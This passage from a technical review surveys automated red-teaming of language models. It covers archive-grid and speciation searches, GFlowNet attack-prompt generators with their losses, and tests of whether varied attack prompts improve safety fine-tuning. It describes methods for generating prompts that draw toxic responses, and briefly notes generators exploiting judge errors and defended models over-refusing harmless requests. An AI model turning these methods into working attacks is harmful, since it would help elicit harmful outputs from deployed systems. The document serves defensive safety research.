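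The grid has 154 cells, with 11 styles for each of the 14 risk categories. Four generators divide the styles between them, and every 400 training steps the program reassigns each style, favouring generators that already produce it often. The program stores successful prompts in a memory with a separate compartment for each cell, so a common kind of prompt can't push out the rare ones. The generators learn from this memory as well as from new prompts, using the flow-network loss explained below.

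Wang and colleagues compared coverage on three target models, with a language model assigning the styles:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| Flow network without categories | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Supervised training with categories | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 98% | 98% |

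The fourth row shows that a generator trained only to imitate example prompts labelled with their categories covered at least as much of the grid as a flow network trained without labels. Much of the coverage therefore seems to come from telling the generator which cell to aim for. The full method then filled most of the remaining cells and raised the harm scores.

Its QD-scores were 102, 94 and 130 out of a possible 154, compared with 80, 77 and 101 for the flow network. The average harm score per filled cell was similar for the two methods (0.69 and 0.70 on the Llama model), so most of the improvement came from filling more cells.

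### Variety that nobody named

A grid rewards only the kinds of variety its designers thought of. On Munshi and colleagues' grid, a prompt about opening hours and one about fines share a cell if they are equally indirect and claim equal authority. The archive keeps only one of them, although they expose different faults. On any grid, the labels also force a new tactic into the nearest existing cell.

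The objection also applies to the evaluation. Wang and colleagues train their generators to fill a grid and then measure how much of that grid they fill, while the rival methods had no such training. They had a different language model relabel the styles to check that the result did not depend on one judge. All the QD-scores fell, but the ranking stayed the same. However, the second judge used the same list of styles, so the check does not show how the method would fare under a different list, which they leave to future work.

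A finer grid helps only to a point. Adding a third feature with ten values to a grid of 100 cells makes 1,000 cells, which take many more queries to fill, and the designers still have to name the feature.

### Groups that form themselves

Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, do without a fixed grid. Their program sorts prompts into groups, called species, as the search proceeds. It compares two prompts u and v by their meaning and by the responses they draw:

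$$d(u,v) = 0.7\cdot\frac{1-\cos(u,v)}{2} + 0.3\, d_{\text{resp}}(u,v)$$

The cosine compares the prompts' embeddings. An automatic moderation service scores each response on eight qualities, such as toxicity, and the second term is the distance between the two lists of scores.

The most successful prompt in each species is its leader. A new prompt joins the species of the nearest leader if the distance between them is below 0.25. Otherwise it goes into a reserve pool, where it may later start a new species. Each species holds at most 25 prompts, so a successful group can't crowd out the others. If a species supplies parents for seven generations without improving, the program stops breeding from it.

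A species can be broad. Two prompts whose responses have identical scores fall within the limit if their cosine similarity is above about 0.29. A leading question and a role-play that are both about Sunday hours could easily end up in the same species.

The method produced between 12 and 28 species in each of five runs. Its highest toxicity score was about 0.73, against 0.47 for the same search without species, although the paper elsewhere gives a maximum of 1.0. The median score of the ten best prompts was 0.66 with species and 0.45 without. An automatic topic model also found more topics with species than without. Prompts from different species were on average 1.93 times as far apart as prompts from the same species, but this is weak evidence of variety because the program had grouped the prompts by distance. Shelar and Desell call the results preliminary and did not compare their method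 with a fixed grid.

Their follow-up, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), weakens the case. It compares two measures of similarity and two ways of forming groups, with ten runs of 2,000 evaluations for each combination. The best prompts became less varied in meaning under every combination, and keeping more species did not reliably keep them more varied.

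The groups also depended on how similarity between prompts was measured. One measure compared sentence embeddings, and the other asked a language model whether each prompt implied the other. One grouping method links prompts in chains, so A and C share a species if both are close to B, even if they are far from each other. This method produced a few large species that mixed unrelated topics when it used the language model's judgements, whereas species based on embeddings mostly kept to one topic.

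Letting groups form themselves removes the list of categories, but designers still influence the groups through their choice of similarity measure. According to *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), each species should represent a distinct attack strategy, but measuring the distance between embeddings does not guarantee this.

### The flow-network target

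Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, need neither cells nor distances. They change how often the generator should write each prompt:

$$\pi(x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x R(x)$$

R(x) is a positive reward, and dividing by Z, the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts, makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the only three prompts for the library assistant had rewards of 0.9 for Sunday hours, 0.9 for an invented book and 0.6 for fines, Z would be 2.4 and the target probabilities would be 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%. A generator that maximises the average reward would never ask about fines.

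Real prompts are far more numerous, so the judge's plain score is a bad choice for R. The earlier estimate gave about 10⁴⁵ ten-token strings, of which fewer than 10¹⁵ were sensible questions. If a judge gives each senseless string 0.2 and each sensible question 0.9, a generator that samples exactly in proportion to these scores will write almost nothing but gibberish. The reward has to favour good prompts much more strongly and account for coherence.

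Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, use a product of two factors. (Their first author is not the Lee of the 2023 paper on Bayesian optimisation.)

$$R(x) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log p(\text{toxic}\,|\,x,y)\big]\Big)\cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

The first factor averages the logarithm of the judge's probability that a response is toxic over several responses, divides the average by β, and exponentiates the result. This factor is 1.5 times as large for a prompt with a probability of 0.9 as for one with 0.6 when β is 1, and about 58 times as large when β is 0.1. The second factor is the prompt's probability under the reference model, which keeps the generator close to ordinary text. A larger γ weakens this factor.

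### The trajectory-balance loss

No one can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so the training program learns an estimate of Z along with the generator. For each prompt, it computes the trajectory-balance loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \big(\log Z_\theta + \log \pi_\theta(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2$$

A trajectory is the series of choices that builds an object, here the tokens of a prompt. The loss has three terms:

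- log Z_θ is the current estimate of the logarithm of the total reward, a single number that training adjusts.
- log π_θ(x) is the log-probability of the prompt under the generator, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.
- log R(x) is the logarithm of the prompt's reward.

If the bracket is zero for every prompt, π_θ(x) equals the target, R(x)/Z_θ. The generator writes a prompt too often if its bracket is positive and too rarely if it is negative.

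If a generator writes the Sunday question 80% of the time and the other two questions 10% each, and Z has its correct value of 2.4, the bracket is +0.76 for the Sunday question, −1.32 for the invented book and −0.92 for the fines. Training therefore makes the Sunday question less likely, even though its reward is tied for the highest. A group-relative update does not make this correction for prompts that are already common.

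The training loss can also be computed on prompts that the generator did not just write. Lee and colleagues draw about half of their training prompts from a store of earlier ones and sample some of the rest at other temperatures. A successful prompt can therefore keep influencing training after the generator has nearly stopped writing it, which removes one cause of irreversible loss of variety.

### A second training stage

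The method was hard to tune. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, two grammatical prompts get almost the same score from the judge, but the reference model's factor contributes about −26 to the log reward of the first and −88 to that of the second, so the target distribution gives the second almost no probability relative to the first. Reducing β gives the judge's score more weight, but then the generator may exploit the judge's mistakes. When Lee and colleagues varied β, the flow network lost either much of its variety or much of its success.

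Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. During flow-network training, the program saves every prompt that passes one threshold for toxicity and another for likelihood. They then train the original pretrained generator to imitate the saved prompts. This stage weights them all equally, so small differences in reward no longer matter. In one experiment, the first stage took nearly 42 hours and the second took about two.

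Adding the second stage raised the flow network's success rate against the small chat model Gemma-2b-it from 12% of prompts to 85%. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 98%, but its prompts were nearly identical to one another. The curiosity rewards of Hong and colleagues produced no successful prompts.

On Llama 2 7B Chat, the first stage saved 9,021 prompts. After the second stage, 63% of the generator's prompts succeeded, with an average embedding distance of 0.68. The curiosity method's prompts had a distance of 0.85, but none of them succeeded, so there were no saved prompts for a second stage to use. This fits the earlier finding that fixed novelty weights let novelty dominate when the target model is hard to provoke. A version with an adjustable weight might have been a stronger baseline than this one, which failed completely.

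Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, repeated the two-stage method with newer models. Against Gemma3-4b, success rose from 8% after supervised training to 79% after both further stages, and average cosine similarity fell from 0.62 to 0.54. They consider the remaining similarity high. They did not test ordinary reinforcement learning or report results for each stage separately.

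### Stable-GFlowNet

*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty partly to the estimate of Z. If the library generator already has the right proportions but the estimate is 24 instead of 2.4, the bracket is +2.3 for every prompt, so each update lowers the probability of whichever prompts are in it. These effects cancel out over many fresh samples, but they add noise in a small batch, and with stored prompts they need not cancel at all.

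Their remedy is to compare prompts in pairs, so that Z drops out:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_1,x_2) = \Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_1)}{\pi_\theta(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\Big]^2$$

In the example above, the generator writes the Sunday question eight times as often as the question about fines, but sampling in proportion to reward would give a ratio of 1.5. The bracketed term is therefore log 8 − log 1.5, or about 1.67, for any Z. Kwon and colleagues prove that this loss has the same optimum as trajectory balance if every prompt has a positive reward and a positive probability.

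They add two filters. The first skips any pair whose log rewards differ by less than a set amount, because the target model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so small differences in reward are often noise. The second, which replaces the reference-model factor, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a prompt and removes the reward if this average falls below a limit. This rejects prompts with a few bizarre tokens without penalising fluent prompts for their length.

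The generator and the target model were both versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Each method wrote 1,024 prompts, and Kwon and colleagues grouped the successful ones into clusters of similar meaning. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Method | Success rate | Clusters of successful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 92% | 3 |
| Curiosity rewards | 37% | 4 |
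| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 33 |
| Flow network, trajectory balance | 94% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

Stable-GFlowNet found over seven times as many clusters of prompts as the earlier flow network, at about the same success rate. Rainbow Teaming also found more clusters than the earlier network, despite fewer successes. The clusters are based on sentence embeddings, so they may separate prompts by subject better than by tactic.

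The advantage was smaller on target models that were not used in training. Against Gemma3-4B, Stable-GFlowNet's prompts formed 35 clusters and Rainbow Teaming's formed 31, a gap well within the variation between runs. Against gpt-oss-20B, the figures were 90 for Stable-GFlowNet and 78 for a model that was only given example prompts.

### Flow networks and the KL penalty

The optimal generator under a KL penalty samples each prompt x with probability proportional to π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β). If γ is 1 and r(x) is the average log-probability that a response is toxic, this expression equals the reward of Lee and colleagues, so a flow network and a KL penalty have the same target. With other values of γ, the flow network's target matches that of Slocum and colleagues' version of the KL penalty, which weights entropy and cross-entropy separately. Lee and colleagues note more generally in a footnote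 that, for sequences, flow networks are equivalent to reinforcement learning that also maximises entropy.

A flow network therefore does not keep prompts varied when its target distribution is narrow. With the reference model and scores from the earlier library table and a small β, a perfectly trained flow network would also write almost only questions about invented books.

Even the average updates agree when the generator learns only from its own fresh prompts. Write f(x) for log π_θ(x) − log R(x). The average gradient of either flow-network loss is then proportional to

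$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The gradient of the KL-penalised objective has the same form with the opposite sign, but training maximises the objective and minimises the loss, so both move the weights in the same direction. Kwon and colleagues note that their pairwise update resembles a standard policy-gradient method that compares each sample with the average of the others. When both methods have the same target, any advantage must come from practical differences in training, such as stored prompts, less noise or settings that are easier to tune.

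The experiments only partly test this. Lee and colleagues' reinforcement learning baseline used the judge's probability, while the flow network used the logarithm of that probability, so the two differed in target as well as training method. The second stage drops the flow-network target by weighting all saved prompts equally, and that stage accounted for most of the success on Gemma-2b-it.

Kwon and colleagues come closer, because they varied the reward and the loss separately. These are the numbers of clusters they found:

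| Reward | Trajectory balance | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 0 | 0 |
| Score times reference probability | 14 | 20 |
| Score, with a limit on total log-probability | 65 | 78 |
| Score, with the filter on unlikely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Each row compares training methods on the same target. The pairwise loss did better in every row where anything succeeded, and adding the noise filter in the last row raised the count from 108 to 121. So the training method matters. But with the reward that most resembles a KL penalty, the count rose only from 14 to 20, a gain similar in size to the variation of about 6.5 between runs of the earlier flow network in the main experiment.

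Changing the target, shown down each column, had the larger effect. Replacing the reference probability with the filter on unlikely tokens raised the count from 14 to 67 with the old loss and from 20 to 108 with the new one. Among fluent prompts, the new target no longer favours those that the reference model writes often. It therefore differs from the optimum under a KL penalty, although reinforcement learning with a whole-prompt entropy bonus and the same filter could also have this target.

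Kwon and colleagues provide cleaner evidence of how the choice of loss affects training, from a test outside language. They trained flow networks to assemble molecules from ten fragments, with about 10¹⁰ possible results and the same target for every loss. Trajectory balance failed to converge when its estimate of Z started at 0 and converged slowly when it started at 10. The pairwise loss, which needs no estimate of Z, converged faster.

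Neither Lee and colleagues nor Kwon and colleagues report a comparison of two prompt generators with the same reward, reference model and stored prompts, one trained with a flow-network loss and the other with KL-penalised reinforcement learning. Without that comparison, the large gains over ordinary reinforcement learning can't be credited to flow networks themselves.

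## Whether varied prompts make the defended model safer

Testers find more of a model's faults with a varied set of prompts, but training on that set won't necessarily make the model safer than training on a narrow one. Suppose developers correct the library assistant with 1,000 versions of the question about Sunday hours. The assistant may learn only the Sunday hours and keep inventing fines. It may instead learn to check visitors' assumptions in general, in which case the narrow set would provide most of the benefit of a broad one. Or it may learn to refuse all questions about opening hours, which would look like an improvement if the test contained only misleading questions.

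To isolate the effect of variety, researchers would have to train copies of one target model on prompt sets that differ in variety but match in size, success rate and coherence. They would then test every copy on harmless requests and on prompts from an independent source. None of the following experiments meets all these conditions.

### Fine-tuning on an archive

One group of researchers used the archive search with ten risk categories and ten styles to build 15 archives against Llama 2 7B Chat, a total of 1,500 prompts. A larger Llama 2 model wrote safe refusals to the 1,200 prompts in 12 of the archives, and the researchers fine-tuned the 7B model on them. The success rate of the other 300 prompts, as judged by GPT-4, then fell from 92% to 0.3%. The success rate of a different automated method fell from 14% to 0%.

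The 0.3% underestimates how often prompts from a new search would succeed, because the 300 test prompts came from the same search as the training prompts, with the same categories and styles. When the researchers ran the search again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded, which is still far below 92%.

The experiment doesn't show that variety caused the improvement, because it didn't compare the training set with a less varied one. The researchers could have made this comparison by training a second copy of the model on the more repetitive prompts that the same search produces without its wording filter.

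### Six training sets of equal size

Lee and colleagues compared training sets when they tested their two-stage flow network. They took 1,024 prompts from each of six methods and explicitly instructed the target model, Gemma-2b-it, to write refusals to them. They then fine-tuned six copies of the model, each on one method's prompts and the matching refusals, and tested every copy on prompts from all six methods.

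The copy trained on the two-stage network's prompts was the most robust to prompts from the other generators trained by reinforcement learning. None of the other five copies could withstand the two-stage network's prompts. Lee and colleagues conclude that varied prompts are important for safety training.

Each set had 1,024 prompts, but the number of useful ones varied widely. At the success rates Lee and colleagues measured on this target model, about 870 of the two-stage network's prompts would have drawn a harmful response. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced about 1,010 successful prompts, but nearly all of them were the same. The curiosity rewards would have produced none, and the other three methods between 40 and 190. Training on the curiosity prompts could only teach the model to refuse requests it already handled safely, so the weakness of the copy trained on them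 is not evidence about whether variety helps.

The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is more informative, because most prompts in both sets worked. It suggests that a thousand copies of one successful prompt are a poor substitute for hundreds of different ones. But few developers would train on a set with so little variety, and the result doesn't show how much variety is enough.

The choice of test prompts also favoured the two-stage flow network. Of the other three generators trained by reinforcement learning, one repeated itself, one never succeeded, and one was the flow network's first stage, whose saved prompts the second stage had learned to imitate. Resistance to these three sets of prompts is weak evidence of resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

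### Training sets with similar success rates

Zhao and colleagues made a more even comparison, with a small GPT-2 model as the target. They used prompts from ordinary reinforcement learning, from the curiosity method with a harm weight of 0.4, and from their own method with a threshold of 0.7. They kept only prompts whose responses scored above 0.5 for toxicity, and paired each prompt with a refusal chosen at random from 50 written by GPT-4 Turbo.

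To preserve the model's general ability, they mixed in two ordinary instructions for every refusal. They used the full collection of ordinary instructions each time, so the three methods should have contributed equal numbers of refusals. They repeated the procedure with three random seeds.

The curiosity and threshold prompts had succeeded about equally often, and the threshold prompts were the most varied in meaning. Ordinary reinforcement learning had succeeded more often, with the least variety. Two further measures are the Vendi score for the wording of successful prompts and the prompts' similarity to a public set of harmful questions:

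| Prompt set | Vendi score for wording | Bigram similarity to the public set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Curiosity, harm weight 0.4 | 0.559 | 0.012 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 0.964 | 0.031 |

Zhao and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on three public collections of harmful prompts. They present the results in a chart and give only the ranking in the text. The models fine-tuned on prompts from the threshold method were the safest, followed by those fine-tuned on prompts from the curiosity method and then from ordinary reinforcement learning.

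The comparison between the curiosity and threshold methods is the best direct evidence here that variety helps, since their success rates were nearly equal and the test prompts came from elsewhere. But their prompts differed in more than variety. The threshold method's prompts were more than twice as similar to an existing collection of harmful questions (last column). If they also resembled the test prompts more closely, the model may have benefited from familiarity instead of variety. Coherence may have differed too, because some curiosity prompts joined words into long hyphenated strings.

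The classifier's mistakes are another possible explanation. One of the printed curiosity prompts is a question about whether cows are unethical, and the classifier gave the response a toxicity score of 73%. The filtering rule would add a harmless question like this to the training set with a refusal as the correct answer. The threshold method's successes held up better when Zhao and colleagues rescored them with another classifier, so its training set probably contained fewer such errors.

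GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Gemma-2b-it and Llama 2 7B Chat are also small and old by current standards. A newer model with more safety training may already refuse most prompts of these kinds, so any benefit could be quite different in size.

### Co-trained target models

More recently, Bullwinkel and colleagues used AdvGRPO to co-train Qwen2.5-7B with a generator of 7 or 14 billion parameters. They compared AdvGRPO with two earlier methods. Self-RedTeam uses a single model as both generator and target, while AdvGame trains two models on pairs of better and worse outputs.

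The table gives the share of test prompts that drew a harmful response, so lower figures are better:

| Training of the target model | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 18.8% | 23.7% | 85.9% | 39.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 22.0% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B generator | 8.1% | 2.0% | 31.7% | 25.7% |
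| AdvGRPO, 14B generator | 4.7% | 1.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% |

With the larger generator, AdvGRPO's target model matched AdvGame's on HarmBench and came close on WildGuardTest, but it failed more than twice as often on WildJailbreak and DAN. Many prompts in those two collections disguise the request with something other than the crime stories AdvGRPO's generator tends to write. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the generator's narrow range of framings may explain the target model's weakness on unfamiliar prompts such as those in DAN.

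This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Bullwinkel and colleagues took AdvGame's results from its own paper and give no figures for how varied its training prompts were. If those prompts were just as narrow, the explanation would fail. The two methods also differ in their training algorithms and rewards, any of which could affect safety. And the earlier variety measurements come from generators trained against a frozen GPT-4.1, so they don't show how varied the prompts were over a whole co-training run. A generator could use one framing at a time and still expose the target model to several over the run.

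Changes not meant to alter variety had sizeable effects on the same two benchmarks. Bullwinkel and colleagues normally train the generator alone before co-training. When they skipped this step, average failure rates over three seeds rose from 21.8% to 32.1% on WildJailbreak and from 22.9% to 29.4% on DAN, although the WildJailbreak results varied widely between seeds. They attribute the difference to the strength of the generator, since a weak one gives the target model few failures to learn from. The better results with the 14-billion-parameter generator fit this explanation.

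Chance is less likely to explain the gap with AdvGame, which was about 13 percentage points. With the full method, the standard deviation between seeds was five to six points on both benchmarks. Some difference between the two methods probably contributes to the gap, but it need not be variety.

Fairly narrow training can also generalise. Co-training with the larger generator reduced failures on WildJailbreak from 86% to 21%, even though the generator tended to use a few fictional settings. More variety might reduce the remaining failures, but a stronger generator with the same few settings might reduce them as much.

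A better test would co-train two target models with equally successful generators, only one of which keeps its variety. Tan and colleagues had part of this design. They ran their system with and without its penalty for resembling past successes, and also trained the generator outside the loop, with no updates to the target model or judge. They then measured the generator's variety and its success against two other models, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B and the better-defended Llama-3.1-8B:

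| Training of the generator | Variety score | Success on Nemotron | Success on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-training with penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Co-training without penalty | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Generator alone with penalty | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Generator alone without penalty | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Co-training preserved much more variety than the penalty did. The more varied generators did worse on the easy model and better on the hard one, which suggests that a single pattern is less likely to work on a well-defended model. But these figures measure only the generator. Tan and colleagues do not report how safe the target model became when they removed the penalty, a result that would help show whether variety protects it.

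The target model became safer with the full system. Over ten rounds, the 14-billion-parameter version's failure rate fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench 2024 and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench. As with the archive experiment, the improvement shows that the whole procedure works, but not how much variety contributed.

### Wording, meaning or strategy

None of these experiments separates the effects of different kinds of variety. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the sets rank in the same order for variety of wording and variety of meaning, and the safety results follow that order, so either kind could be responsible. The researchers did not count strategies, which might have followed the same order. The suggestion by Bullwinkel and colleagues concerns strategy, but it rests on a comparison with a method whose range of strategies they did not measure.

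A study could separate them by building sets of prompts that each vary in only one respect. For the library assistant, the first set might contain 1,000 wordings of a leading question about Sunday hours. The second might contain leading questions about 1,000 different facts. The third might target the Sunday hours with ten tactics, such as role-play and false quotations, with 100 wordings of each. All the prompts would have to succeed against the original assistant and be equally coherent.

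The researchers could train one copy of the assistant on each set, then test all three copies on new facts and new tactics. The second set seems more likely to help with new facts and the third with new tactics, while the first may help with neither. If so, the best kind of variety would depend on which attacks the developers expect, and a single score for overall safety would not show this.

### Refusals and general ability

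A target model that refuses everything passes every test of harmful prompts, so safety gains mean little unless ordinary use is also tested. Zhao and colleagues found that their training generally did not lower scores on four tests of general ability, and Lee and colleagues found no significant change on six tasks. Such tests are mostly multiple choice, and a model that has started refusing harmless requests may still choose the correct answers.

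Bullwinkel and colleagues measured these refusals directly, using harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. During co-training, they also included harmless requests and rewarded the target model for answering them helpfully. These are the shares of harmless requests that the models answered:

| Training of the target model | WildJailbreak, harmless | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 99.2% | 95.6% |
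| AdvGame | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B generator | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B generator | 88.8% | 93.6% |

The larger generator made the target model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests from WildJailbreak, even though the harmless training requests came from the same dataset. AdvGame's model refused nearly a fifth of the XSTest requests, so some of its safety advantage may come from greater caution. But it answered more of the harmless WildJailbreak requests than the model trained with the larger generator, so caution probably doesn't explain all of that advantage.

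The defended models' general ability changed little. With the larger generator, AdvGRPO's target model lost no more than 0.7 percentage points on any of four tests of knowledge, factual accuracy, reasoning and instruction-following. In the archive experiment, where the model was trained on refusals alone, scores fell by 0.5 points in mathematics and 0.7 in general knowledge. Tan and colleagues gave the target model a reward of 1 for a safe and helpful response, 0 for a plain refusal and −1 for an unsafe response. Scores changed by between −2.2 and +2.6 points across three model sizes and four tests.

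None of these comparisons isolates the effect of variety on refusals. Training on a narrow range of prompts could plausibly increase refusals. If nearly all the harmful training prompts are written as crime fiction, the target model might learn to refuse novelists as well as attackers. Developers could check for this by including ordinary requests about crime novels in the harmless test set.
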